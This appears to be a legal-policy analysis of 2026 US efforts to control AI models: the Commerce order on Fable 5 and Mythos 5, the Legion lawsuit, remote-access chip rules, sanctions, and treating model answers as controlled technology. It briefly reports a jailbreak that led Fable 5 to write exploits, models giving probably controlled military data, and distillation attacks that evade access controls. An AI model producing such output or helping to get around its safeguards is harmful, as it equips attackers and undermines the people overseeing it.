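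The Harvard Law Review essay predicted that Commerce would make this argument and gives two replies. The first is that the chance a customer will distill a model gives only potential access to whatever distillation might yield, and BIS has said that potential access is not a release. The second is that releasing object code doesn't count as releasing source code just because someone could laboriously reverse-engineer it, so providing an answer shouldn't count as releasing the model just because distillation is possible.

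The first reply is weaker against a developer that has actually trained a student model, because the developer's access is no longer just potential. Even then, Commerce would have to say what technology the provider had revealed. The student has different weights from its teacher, and perhaps a different architecture. In the Microsoft Research experiment, the students learned to give better answers without learning any of GPT-5's weights. The EAR's definition of release depends on what someone finds out about an item, not on whether they build something that behaves similarly.

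The distillation argument also supports a much narrower order than the one Lutnick sent. The Microsoft Research team used 200,000 answers. A Canadian accountant who asks Fable 5 for help with a spreadsheet doesn't get nearly enough answers to copy it, but the letter had no exception for small users. A rule based on the distillation argument would presumably start with customers who send very large numbers of prompts, or with companies known to train models.

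So the argument is much better as a reason for Congress to change the law than as a reading of the law as it stood in June 2026. The House had already passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled technology, and both Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown take the bill as a sign that the agency lacked that power. The order had a firm legal basis where it covered sending the weights abroad or showing them to foreign staff, but it probably went beyond what the EAR allow where it barred foreign customers from prompting the models.

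Financial sanctions are another possible route. The Treasury Department already restricts some cloud-based services to Russia under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which covers a wide range of transactions as well as exports. Lutnick's letter did not rely on IEEPA, which has its own exemption for information.

### Who loses access under a ban like this

Few of the people who lost access to Fable 5 can have been training a rival model, since Anthropic described it as a commercial product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, had built its litigation software on Fable 5. Under a ban on training with the model's outputs, Legion's Canadian staff could have kept using it for other work.

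Foreign employees of the developer are a harder case, since they may work with the weights as well as the hosted model. Rozenshtein warned that barring them could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, go further and argue that such a ban locks most engineers at US laboratories out of their own models, because up to 70 percent of technical staff there are foreign-born. This overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, to whom the order did not apply. The group on work visas is smaller, but it could still include people a safety team can't easily replace.

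The order also cut off people who were defending computer networks. Mythos 5's users were security partners Anthropic had chosen, and they lost access along with everyone else. The June 26 exemption restored the model to a group of US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Four days later, Anthropic was still asking the government to let it expand access to its other partners, including those abroad. A security team in an allied country that uses Mythos 5 to look for vulnerabilities in a power company's software is doing what the US government wants allies to do, and a ban on training with the model's outputs would not prevent that work.

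A ban on training with a model's outputs would not have addressed the jailbreak, however. A hacker who gets Fable 5 to write an exploit can use that exploit immediately, without training anything. If the danger was as serious as Sacks said, the government had to restrict access or force a change to the safeguards. Nationality was still a poor way to choose whom to restrict. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, a criminal with a US passport could have kept using the jailbreak while a hospital in Toronto lost access.

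The order also did not fully prevent distillation. It applied to the models, and nothing in the published extracts restricts answers a customer had already received. An American company could have collected Fable 5's answers and trained its own model on them, or sold them to a developer in Shanghai, without exporting the model. A training-use ban would cover the training in both cases, but it would be harder to enforce in Shanghai.

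The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model, GLM-5.2, and promoted it as one that any business could download and run itself. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat the release as a response to the order. Z.ai could hardly have built the model in a day, so it probably responded through the timing or the advertising. Still, customers who had just lost a US model without warning had good reason to want one that nobody else could switch off.

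### The lawsuit and the questions from Congress

Legion sued on June 23 in the federal district court in Washington. It asked the judge to vacate the order and signaled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026). In its complaint, Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5*, 2026) and argued that the order "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest". It also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims power over an issue of great economic or political importance. Rasser regards this as Legion's most consequential argument because the Supreme Court had struck down the administration's emergency tariffs in February in a case where the doctrine was central.

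The outcome of *Legion LegalTech v. United States* is unclear, since press coverage records the filing but no ruling, dismissal or withdrawal. Anthropic restored Fable 5 a week after the suit began, which gave Legion most of what it wanted. Courts usually decline to decide disputes that are over, although a defendant can't always end a case by stopping what it was doing. Legion could argue that the dispute isn't over because Lutnick, in the June 26 letter, claimed the right to adjust the license requirements "should circumstances change". Anthropic negotiated rather than going to court.

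During those negotiations, the government also got OpenAI to limit a release without an export order. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to what it called a "small group of trusted partners" and gave the government their names. The company described this as a short-term step toward a wider release in the following weeks. Semafor called the partners "government-approved", which suggests a larger official role than OpenAI's wording does. Because the arrangement was formally voluntary, nobody had to show that access was an export. The arrangement also kept the model from most Americans, which an export control cannot do.

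OpenAI presented the limited release as part of its work on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed on June 2. Under that order, developers may give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, so that officials can test them and help choose trusted partners for early use. The order expressly does not create a licensing or preclearance requirement. But Kessler warned at the July hearing that BIS could restrict the spread of a model whose developer did not take part, according to S&P Global. That makes participation less voluntary than the order's text suggests. Anthropic had worked with the government on testing Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but still received Lutnick's letter three days after launch.

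Five Democratic senators wrote to Lutnick and other senior officials about the order on August 3. In their letter, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), they accepted that the government may have had real security concerns but called its approach "ad hoc and unpredictable". They argued that customers who can't rely on US models will turn to Chinese ones, and asked Congress and the administration to create a public process in law.

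The senators also asked the administration nine questions, several of which concern the legal problems with the June order. They asked whether it intends to use export controls against foreign nationals inside the United States, and how that would fit with existing law. They also asked how officials will tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger, how a company can challenge a decision, and what authority officials have to request changes to a model informally when an export control may follow. The senators requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. It is unclear whether they received one.

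## Remote access to chips: the House bill, the training guidance and the November 2026 rule

Remote access became a problem for chips before it did for models. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, and since November 2023 the restriction has also covered their operations abroad. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), an exporter needs a license to send such chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, wherever the receiving office is. The Shanghai company's subsidiary in Tokyo therefore could not buy the chips without a license, but it could rent the same chips from a Japanese data center.

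Before November 2026, US controls did not stop data centers from giving remote access to chips to customers in places where shipping the chips would have required a license, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). This was because of BIS's 2009 opinion that the EAR do not cover the rental of computing capacity. Representative Bill Huizenga objected in a House debate recorded in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), saying, "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either."

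That argument is stronger for chips than for hosted models, because a hosted model's customer gets only answers. Someone who rents chips can load any software and data, train a model and leave with the weights, which is most of what an owner could do.

BIS already had some influence over rentals because it could attach conditions to export licenses for the chips. In a January 2026 rule on chip exports to China, published in the Federal Register, it required buyers to screen their own customers and "prevent unauthorized remote access". Such conditions apply only to buyers who need a license, so they did not cover data centers in countries where chips could be exported without one.

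### The May 2025 guidance on training

BIS first addressed rented chips directly on May 13, 2025, the day Commerce announced it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Its two-page *BIS Policy Statement on Controls* (2025) explains when existing controls on weapons and military intelligence apply to training AI models for companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. The statement is the closest precedent in export law for a rule based on training.

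The statement describes training as feeding large quantities of data into a model while optimization algorithms evaluate its outputs and improve its performance. This excludes running a finished model but includes distillation, because the description does not restrict where the data comes from, so data from a US model counts.

A company may need a license to send chips to a cloud provider that will use them to train a model for a D:5 company. A provider may need one to start using chips it already has for that purpose, which counts as an in-country transfer. A US person may need one to provide support, or perform "any contract, service, or employment", that may assist the training.

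None of these needs a license under the statement unless the party also knows that the model will serve a military-intelligence or weapons-of-mass-destruction end use or user. A company can often find out from corporate records whom the training is for, but the model's use may not be settled when training begins, because the same general-purpose model could end up in both a shopping app and an intelligence agency. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* stresses that awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge, but a general suspicion that Chinese companies might help their government would probably fall short.

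BIS published a separate list of eleven red flags to help companies spot chips on their way to forbidden users. The law firm Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* gives several examples:

- The customer never bought advanced chips before October 2022.
- The customer is vague about its location or its parent company.
- The recipient has no apparent need for computing on a large scale.
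- A party's address resembles one on a US restricted list.

Most of these signs concern who the customer is. The one about need comes closest to addressing purpose, but it doesn't help exporters tell a training run from other heavy computing, let alone a weapons model from a chatbot. According to Wiley's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS also advised exporters to look harder at data centers able to run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips, because such sites could supply many chips for training.

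The guidance is not a regulation, but it makes it harder for exporters to claim ignorance. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) explains that the documents give exporters "knowledge" that can trigger a license requirement for items that would otherwise need none.

BIS also warned that it may put foreign parties on the Entity List for training models that "could support" the same end uses, even if nobody has violated the EAR. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025) points out that this could punish companies whose work has no other connection to the EAR. The operator of a data center that depends on US chips may fear being listed more than the license requirement, because BIS would not have to prove what the operator knew.

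The wording on US persons might cover a model's answers. If a US developer sold answers to a Chinese laboratory, knowing that the laboratory would use them to train a model for Chinese military intelligence, the developer would be performing a service that may assist the training. It would seem to need a license even though no chips or weights had moved. BIS may not have had this case in mind, since the statement's title refers to chips and "other commodities". This would also be a very narrow training-use ban, because a US developer that sold the same answers for training an ordinary commercial chatbot would need no license under it.

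### The Remote Access Security Act

The House passed the *Remote Access Security Act* on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby, a website that tracks legislation. The bill would give Commerce an express power over remote access. ECRA already controls items and certain activities of US persons. The bill would add controls on foreign persons' remote access to items and extend ECRA's licensing provisions to those who provide the access. Commerce would no longer have to argue, as it did in June, that access is an export.

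The bill defines remote access as a foreign person accessing an item subject to US jurisdiction through a network connection, from somewhere other than the item's physical location. The Secretary of Commerce must also determine that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. The definition covers both deliberate and negligent access, but the bill does not change the standard for criminal liability.

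The House bill does not list particular risks or limit its definition to people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. In the debate, Representative Michael Baumgartner said the definition covered "foreign persons of concern" from those four countries, and gave three examples of what they might do: carry out surveillance that undermines human rights, train AI models for weapons or cyberattacks, or use offensive hacking tools. The country limit and the examples both appear in a narrower *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), which four senators from both parties had introduced in December.

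| | House bill, as passed | Senate bill, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Any item subject to US jurisdiction under ECRA | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea |
| User's location | Anywhere except where the item is | Outside the United States |
| Type of service | Any network connection | Cloud infrastructure only |
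| Finding by the Secretary | Use "could pose" a serious risk | Use "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| Duration | No end date | Ten years |

The House bill could probably cover a hosted model even if it is not on the Commerce Control List. The bill requires only that an item be subject to US jurisdiction, and unpublished software in the United States usually is, even when it is EAR99. Mayer Brown's doubt about whether weights count as technology would remain, but the program that runs them is plainly software. If the Secretary made the finding about risk, Commerce could require a license for foreigners to use that program remotely. The requirement would also cover a foreign engineer in Texas who prompted a server in Virginia, even though the deemed-export rule excludes object code.

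Commerce might also be able to use the bill to regulate access to hosted models because of the chips they run on, though this reading seems strained. The most advanced AI processors are controlled items, and a hosted model uses a processor to answer every prompt. If sending a prompt counts as accessing the processor, the bill could cover any model on a server with such chips, including an open model whose published weights are outside the EAR. But few people would describe asking a chatbot a question as accessing a chip, and Baumgartner's own example was a Chinese firm renting a cluster of chips in an overseas data center.

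The Senate bill covers only "Infrastructure as a Service", a federal category for renting basic computing resources on which customers run software of their own choice. It would not cover an ordinary hosted model, because the customer uses the provider's software. It could cover a Chinese company that rents chips to train a student model. The bill's examples of serious risk include training models that make weapons of mass destruction easier to build, attack computers automatically or evade human control. In these examples the danger comes from what the new model can do, so training a harmless student on a US model's answers would not match any of them.

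The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, which also has the Senate version. The House bill was still in committee in early August 2026, according to the legislative tracker PolicySoup. BIS then acted without the bill.

### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026; RIN 0694-AK50), took effect on November 19, 2026. It regulates rentals by controlling the chips that a data center needs. The agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, an unusual origin for a Commerce regulation. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce relied on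 ECRA to skip the usual advance notice and comment. The public can comment until January 19, 2027.

The new section, 15 C.F.R. 744.24, requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, when the party doing so knows that a data center will use them to provide a significant amount of computing power to a company that is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is. BIS reviews applications case by case. The restriction depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, although Johnson describes it as applying to data centers in countries under an arms embargo. Its main targets are data centers in other countries, such as the one in Japan.

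The rule can apply to chips that left the United States years ago or were never there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. A change of use also counts as a transfer. If the Japanese operator bought its chips to serve local universities and later rented a large share of them to a Chinese company, it would then need a license, even though the chips had not moved.

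By treating a change in use this way, BIS uses its power over items to regulate a service. This approach is harder to apply to operators that already had such customers, since their use of the chips hasn't changed. BIS gave them 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Those restrictions would hurt any operator that needs more US chips, whether or not its existing service violates the EAR. Morrison Foerster, which advises technology companies, calls some of BIS's assertions about earlier data center deals "significant but contestable".

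"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing power. A chip's score is its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. In standard servers, these would draw roughly one megawatt, a tenth of the level at which BIS had advised extra scrutiny in 2025. BIS counts data centers together if they are networked to work as one. In its summary, BIS refers to computing power for "an entity", so it is somewhat unclear whether an operator must add up what several Chinese customers use.

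Such a cluster is small for training a frontier model from scratch but very large for distillation. If it did 16-bit calculations at 40 percent of top speed, it would perform about $3 \times 10^{17}$ operations a second. Reaching $10^{26}$ operations, the threshold in the old control on weights, would take more than ten years. Training the largest student in the Microsoft Research experiment, estimated earlier at $5 \times 10^{19}$ operations, would take less than three minutes. A Chinese company could therefore do a great deal of distillation on rented chips without coming near the limit.

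Unlike the 2025 guidance, the rule treats training and inference alike. The license test depends on the amount of computing power. BIS says in one place that it wants to undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models, and in another that it wants to prevent the "training or running" of such models. It exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that online retailers and social media companies use, because they "do not pose the same national security threat". These systems spend much of their time running trained models to rank products or videos, so the exemption would make little sense if the rule didn't cover inference.

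It is less clear whether selling a model's answers counts as providing compute. Suppose a US developer runs its model in the Japanese data center and sells access to Chinese companies. BIS refers to "direct or indirect access" to computing power, provided "to or for" a covered company, which is broad enough to include chips that process a Chinese customer's prompts. But the customer can't run its own programs on the chips, and BIS has long distinguished the use of hosted software from an export. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows that older position without entirely overturning it. BIS's summary and press release do not mention hosted models or APIs.

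A developer in this position would have reason to ask BIS before serving large Chinese customers. Most individual customers would fall below the threshold, because few companies send enough prompts to keep 760 chips busy. The risk is greater for a provider with many Chinese customers if it has to count their combined usage.

The rule probably doesn't cover a prompt sent from Shanghai to a model running in Virginia. BIS says the control covers data centers "wherever located", but the license requirement applies only to exports, reexports and in-country transfers. A developer that already has its chips in Virginia does none of these by answering a prompt. The House bill would close that gap because it would regulate the access itself.

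The rule also formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, ending the confusion over it. BIS removed 4E091, the Commerce Control List's separate entry for model weights. Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license because of the risk of diversion, with an exception for US-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements.

### Headquarters or purpose

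The rentals below show how the 2025 guidance and the November rule differ. In each one, a data center in Japan buys new chips for the job, and the seller knows the facts given.

| Customer and use | License under the 2025 guidance? | License under the November rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese company trains a commercial chatbot on 2,000 H100s | No, without knowledge of a weapons or military-intelligence use | Yes |
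| Chinese company runs a finished chatbot on 2,000 H100s | No | Yes |
| Chinese retailer runs product recommendations on 2,000 H100s | No | No, because of the exemption |
| Chinese company trains a model for military intelligence on 100 H100s | Yes | No, because it is below the threshold |
| Singaporean company with no Chinese parent trains a chatbot on 2,000 H100s | No | No |

An operator can check where a customer is headquartered before providing any service. Company registries, contracts and payment records usually show where a firm is based, and BIS expects "robust due diligence" on direct and indirect ownership. A Chinese developer could still evade the headquarters test by renting through a reseller or a new company whose owners are hard to trace. The test also has no exception for harmless work, so a Chinese airline that wanted a very large cluster for weather forecasting would need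 the same license as a developer of hacking tools.

The purpose of a training run is much harder to establish in advance. A cloud operator that sees a customer keep hundreds of chips busy for weeks, with heavy traffic between them, may reasonably guess that the customer is training a model. But the operator usually can't see what the model is learning, and customers often have good commercial reasons to keep that private. It is even harder to know who will use the finished weights, because the customer can copy them and send them elsewhere. Officials are most likely to prove a forbidden purpose afterwards, using contracts, messages or an informant.

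In its November rule, BIS in effect used the number of chips a company rents as a proxy for their purpose, assuming that a company renting so many might be training or running an advanced model. The exemption for recommender systems brings back some of the difficulty of determining purpose. A social media company could rent 5,000 chips to rank videos and then switch them to training a chatbot, and an operator relying on the exemption would need some way to notice.

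A provider of hosted models could check where its customers are headquartered much as a data center operator could, though it may have millions of customers instead of a few dozen. The amount a customer buys would be a weaker guide than it is for chips. The chip threshold excludes small customers who can't build much with what they rent, but a few hundred thousand answers from a model can make a useful training set, and an ordinary business might buy that many for a help desk.

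### Banning the service under sanctions law

The government can also ban a service without tying it to an item. In June 2024, the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control prohibited US persons from supplying certain cloud-based services to anyone in Russia. The ban took effect that September and covers services for software that companies use to manage their business or to design and manufacture products. Because it rests on IEEPA rather than ECRA, Treasury did not have to show that a Russian engineer who used design software on a US server had received an export of the software. Whether the ban applies depends on the customer's location, not on what the customer is designing.

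Treasury could write a similar ban for hosted models, covering customers in China or companies with headquarters there. This access ban would have a much firmer basis than Lutnick's letter, because it would regulate the service openly and cover servers in Virginia as well as Japan. The President would first need a declared national emergency that covered the threat. A ban on all use by Chinese companies would also be a far larger economic measure than the one against Russia, which was already under heavy sanctions by 2024.

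The main legal obstacle is IEEPA's exemption for information, which stops the President from using the act to prohibit exports of "information or informational materials", even indirectly. A provider could argue that the exemption covers a model's answers. Under Treasury's sanctions regulations, it generally does not cover material that does not yet exist when the parties make their deal, and a model generates its answer only after the customer asks. That favors the government, but the regulations are Treasury's own reading of the exemption, and a court might not apply that reading to a service whose whole product is text.

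## Treating individual answers as controlled technology

The government could also leave customers' access alone and control only certain answers. On this theory, an answer that contains the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item is technology, and sending it to a user abroad is an export. Commerce would not have to argue that using a model releases the model, because the text of the answer crosses the border. Lutnick's June letter named two models but did not single out any answers. Rozenshtein nevertheless thinks the EAR's definition of technology arguably extends to a model's outputs, for example when they would help someone carry out a cyberattack.

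The fullest case for the theory is *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, a Just Security article from the Law Reform Institute, a legal policy group. It argues that the definitions depend on what the information is for, not on whether an engineer or a model wrote it.

The institute also tested models from four leading US developers, asking plain questions about several categories of military equipment without using jailbreaks. In at least one category, every model produced information that would probably count as controlled "technical data" under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's separate rules for military items. An expert who used to do such analyses for the State Department helped assess the answers. Nobody built anything from the answers, so the test does not show that they were correct. The institute kept the categories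 secret for safety reasons, which makes its result hard to check.

### One request, element by element

The Bureau of Industry and Security's definitions include an abstract example in which product X is on the Commerce Control List if it operates at 400 MHz or more. A manufacturer can reach 399 MHz with production technologies A, B and C, and 400 MHz or more by adding D and E. Suppose a user in Shanghai asks a US-hosted model how to make a 450 MHz version of X, and the model returns a page explaining D.

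The page has to count as technology. A page about the price of X would not, but an explanation of D does.

Under the EAR's *General Technology Note*, as reproduced by the University of Washington, the technology must also be "required" for the controlled product. BIS applies that word only to the portion "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled performance, which here means technologies D and E. If the model had explained only A, B and C, the control on technology for X would not cover the answer, even though the manufacturer uses all five.

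A model can also be wrong. A convincing but false account of D would not let anyone reach 400 MHz, so it is doubtful that such an account is "necessary" for anything. The provider might have to build X to find out whether an account is true.

Even a correct account of D falls outside the EAR if it is already public. According to BIS, the EAR excludes published information, the results of fundamental research, material taught in a university's catalog courses and the contents of published patents.

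If no exclusion applies, sending the page to Shanghai is an export. If the same user were in Texas on a work visa, sending it to them would be a deemed export to China.

Whether the provider needs a license then depends on the destination. In *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) note that exporters can send certain biological technologies without a license to members of the Australia Group, whose 43 participants coordinate controls on chemical and biological weapons. A control on answers could therefore require a license to answer a user in China but not one in Canada.

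The theory that an individual answer can be controlled technology sets no minimum volume, so one page about D is enough. BIS can also require a license for technology that is not on its control list by sending a company an "is-informed" letter. *Don't Forget the Catch-All Basics*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, gives the example of otherwise uncontrolled technology that someone might use to develop a missile.

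A control on answers would do little against distillation, because ordinary answers about coding, mathematics or reasoning would mostly remain uncontrolled. Suppose one answer in a thousand is controlled, and a customer asks for 200,000, the number in the Microsoft Research experiment. If the provider withholds every controlled answer, the customer still gets 199,800 to train on. A capable enough student model might later work out a withheld answer by itself, using skills it learned from answers that nobody had reason to control.

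### Classifying answers as the model writes them

The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control the sending of items". The Just Security article argues that the foreign user is the recipient and so cannot be the exporter, which leaves the company that built the model and gave the user access. BIS said in a 2011 opinion that a cloud provider does not export its customers' data, but this does little to help an AI provider, because its customer did not have the information before the model supplied it. Responsibility is less clear if the developer sells API access to a Texas company that runs a chatbot for people abroad, because the Texas company chose those users but only the developer can retrain the model.

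Whoever is responsible has to classify each answer before the user sees it. A specialist may need hours to decide whether a single document is controlled. The decision also depends on the user's nationality and location, which users can misstate, and on whether the information is already public. The article describes a "trilemma" in which developers can't classify answers reliably in real time, can't block whole technical fields without making their products much less useful, and can't safely ignore the law.

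AI may help with some of this. Alotaibi, Lisitsa and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Export Control Screening*, had GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 screen descriptions of British research projects against the UK's control list. After assessing more than 1,400 outputs, they concluded that the models could support early screening but needed structured prompts and human oversight. Current models are much stronger, so the technical side of the judgment has probably become easier, but they still can't determine a user's citizenship from a prompt.

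Screening answers would also produce many false alarms. If one answer in 100,000 is controlled, and a classifier catches 99 percent of those while wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of the rest, it will flag about a hundred harmless answers for each controlled one. A provider could accept that error rate in a few dangerous fields, but probably not across the whole Commerce Control List, which covers much ordinary engineering.

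The provider's knowledge affects the penalty more than the license requirement. Civil liability for an unauthorized export is strict, so a user's jailbreak doesn't automatically excuse the provider. A crime under ECRA requires a willful violation, according to a Justice Department forfeiture complaint. A provider that knows its model outputs D and does nothing therefore faces much more legal risk than one surprised by a new jailbreak.

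Treating individual answers as controlled technology gives developers mixed incentives to test their models. Testing can show a developer that its model gives controlled answers, which makes it harder for the developer to claim ignorance later. Bloomfield and colleagues also point out that many leading biosecurity experts are foreign nationals, so sharing controlled test results with them can be a deemed export. Getting a license can take a month or more, while developers try to finish such tests in weeks. But they also argue that the risk of liability for answers to the public should make companies test more carefully, provided they can do so legally.

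They want BIS and the State Department to protect good-faith evaluations by promising faster license decisions and confirming that such evaluations do not violate the controls on US persons. They also propose exceptions that would let approved organizations share results with foreign specialists without a license for each case. Conditions might include staff screening, a limit to low-risk countries, record-keeping and audits. OpenAI asked the White House for a similar general authorization in October 2025.

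The Law Reform Institute's article proposes strict expectations for answers to the public in the most sensitive fields and looser ones in other fields. It also recommends that the government consider whether foreign models would give the same answer. BIS can already relax a control when foreign suppliers offer a comparable item, but it does so item by item, and a single Chinese model can write about thousands of items. For internal use at AI companies, the article recommends the technology control plans that universities and defense contractors already use, with staff screening and logs of who asked the model what.

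Concentrating on a few fields looks workable, because developers already run classifiers for dangerous subjects such as cyberattacks. But they would need BIS to tell them which fields matter most. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) reports that Commerce is emphasizing enforcement and engaging less with industry, which makes detailed guidance less likely.

### Is an answer published?

Models learn largely from public text, so the exclusion for published information covers much of what they write. Under 15 C.F.R. 734.7 (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*), unclassified technology or software is published when someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". This can be through public libraries, open conferences, public websites or subscriptions open to anyone. Some encryption software remains controlled even after publication, as do online files ready to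 run on a machine that makes guns.

A model can also combine scattered facts into something that no single source contains. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that such a combination may be new controlled information even if every document in the training data was public. This seems right when the model infers something its sources don't state. An engineer who worked out a new technique from ten public papers would have unpublished technology, and it is hard to see why the result should be different for a model. If the model only listed the papers' findings, the case for control would be much weaker.

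A provider might argue instead that the answer itself is published, because anyone can subscribe to the service and ask the same question. The Law Reform Institute replies that a model writes each answer for one recipient, which is not distribution to the public. The regulation supports this reply because it refers to subscriptions for obtaining "the published information", and the page about D did not exist until the user asked for it. A provider that turns away customers from certain countries would also struggle to call its subscriptions unrestricted.

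The Harvard Law Review essay calls the exclusion a plausible defense for Anthropic because it covers widely disseminated software. But that argument is about the models, and Anthropic keeps their weights secret.

The exclusion could also remove a control that already applies. If a user in Ohio received the page about D and posted it on a public website, the regulation's wording suggests that anyone could then send the same text abroad without a license.

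### The Berman Amendment and the First Amendment

IEEPA's exemption for information, known as the Berman Amendment, limits sanctions under that act. ECRA has no such exemption, so the amendment would not stop Commerce from controlling a model's answer as technology. It is more relevant to a Treasury ban on hosted models, or to the sanctions in the bills against model extraction.

Legion argued in its lawsuit that Fable 5 and its outputs were informational materials. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The court therefore never ruled on that argument.

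Lawyers have argued over the same exemption in litigation about US sanctions on the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, which forbid Americans to provide the prosecutor with services. The *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) cites the exemption as one reason the case presents no live dispute. Opponents of the sanctions had argued, in a brief published by the civil liberties group ACLU (2025), that a ban on services restricts speech by its content when the service consists of words. The government called the burden on speech incidental. A hosted language model is also a service that consists largely of words, so a sanctions ban on such models would raise the same dispute.

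The First Amendment applies to Commerce as well as Treasury. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that it probably protects text that people produce using a language model as a tool, and that restricting API access would be a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. A license requirement for individual answers would also make people get official permission first.

The closest precedent is *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, in which a professor challenged an export rule that required a license to publish encryption code. A federal appeals panel held in 1999 that the human-readable source code was expressive, but the court later withdrew the opinion.

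A more recent decision gives the government more freedom to restrict code. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) considered a state law against distributing files for 3D-printed guns. She wrote for the court that the First Amendment does not cover "[p]urely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent". Whether it covers a particular file depends on how people use the file, who is communicating with whom, and why. The challengers lost because their complaint did not include those facts, and they have since asked the Supreme Court to take the case.

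Under that approach, a provider would have a weak First Amendment claim for a file that runs directly on a machine. The page about D is harder for the government to restrict because it explains something to a human reader. The government could cite Krause's comparison with aeronautical charts, which convey information but have been treated by courts as technical tools outside the First Amendment. Even if the amendment covers the page, the government can restrict it for a strong enough reason, and keeping weapons designs from a hostile military is a strong one.

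The fact that the page is unpublished helps the government less under the First Amendment than under section 734.7, because private conversation is also speech. But it does distinguish the case from *Bernstein*, where the professor wanted to publish to the world. A control on answers under the EAR would generally leave Americans free to publish the same information.

### Between access and training

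When a single answer does the harm, as with the Fable 5 jailbreak, a control on individual answers fits the danger better than a ban on access or on training use. A training-use ban would not prevent that answer, and an access ban would prevent it only by cutting off harmless customers too.

Treating an answer as controlled technology also differs from an access ban because the answer remains subject to the EAR after delivery. If the Shanghai company gave the page about D to a factory elsewhere in China, that would be an in-country transfer and might need another license. BIS could also grant the first license on the condition that the company not train a model on the page. That condition would be a training-use ban covering a single page, and it would be just as hard to check from Washington.

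The control would probably not extend to a student model trained on the answers. The EAR cover foreign technology that mixes in or draws on controlled US technology, but for most destinations only when the controlled US technology makes up more than 25 percent of the total value. Even if a model's weights count as technology, which is disputed, a few controlled pages among 200,000 answers would rarely come close to that share.

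## Two bills against copying models through queries

In 2026, members of both chambers of Congress proposed to punish foreign companies that query US models in order to train their own. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, on April 15, in response to reported distillation campaigns by Chinese developers. Four senators introduced S. 5252, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, or BLADE Act, in August. Under these bills, whether a company is punished would depend on how it got a model's answers and what it wanted them for, whereas a control on individual answers depends on what each answer contains.

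Under both bills, officials would identify and publicly name foreign companies that copy models, and restrict business with them. Neither bill makes copying a model a crime. An American company that copied one would face the same consequences as it does now, such as a lawsuit for breach of contract.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8283 by 43 votes to none on April 22, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). It adopted one change, Huizenga's own *Amendment to H.R. 8283* (2026), which replaced the State Department or its Secretary with Commerce in nine places. Under the introduced text, State would have assessed the attacks and published the list of attackers, while Commerce would have reported to Congress and watched for new attacks. The amendment made Commerce responsible for all four tasks. It also deleted a phrase under which the President would have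 imposed sanctions through the Secretary of State. It did not change the definition of an attack.

### What counts as an attack

Under the House bill, a model extraction attack is the "unauthorized extracting" of a closed model's capabilities to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The querying must also do at least one of these things:

- It gets around the owner's access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions.
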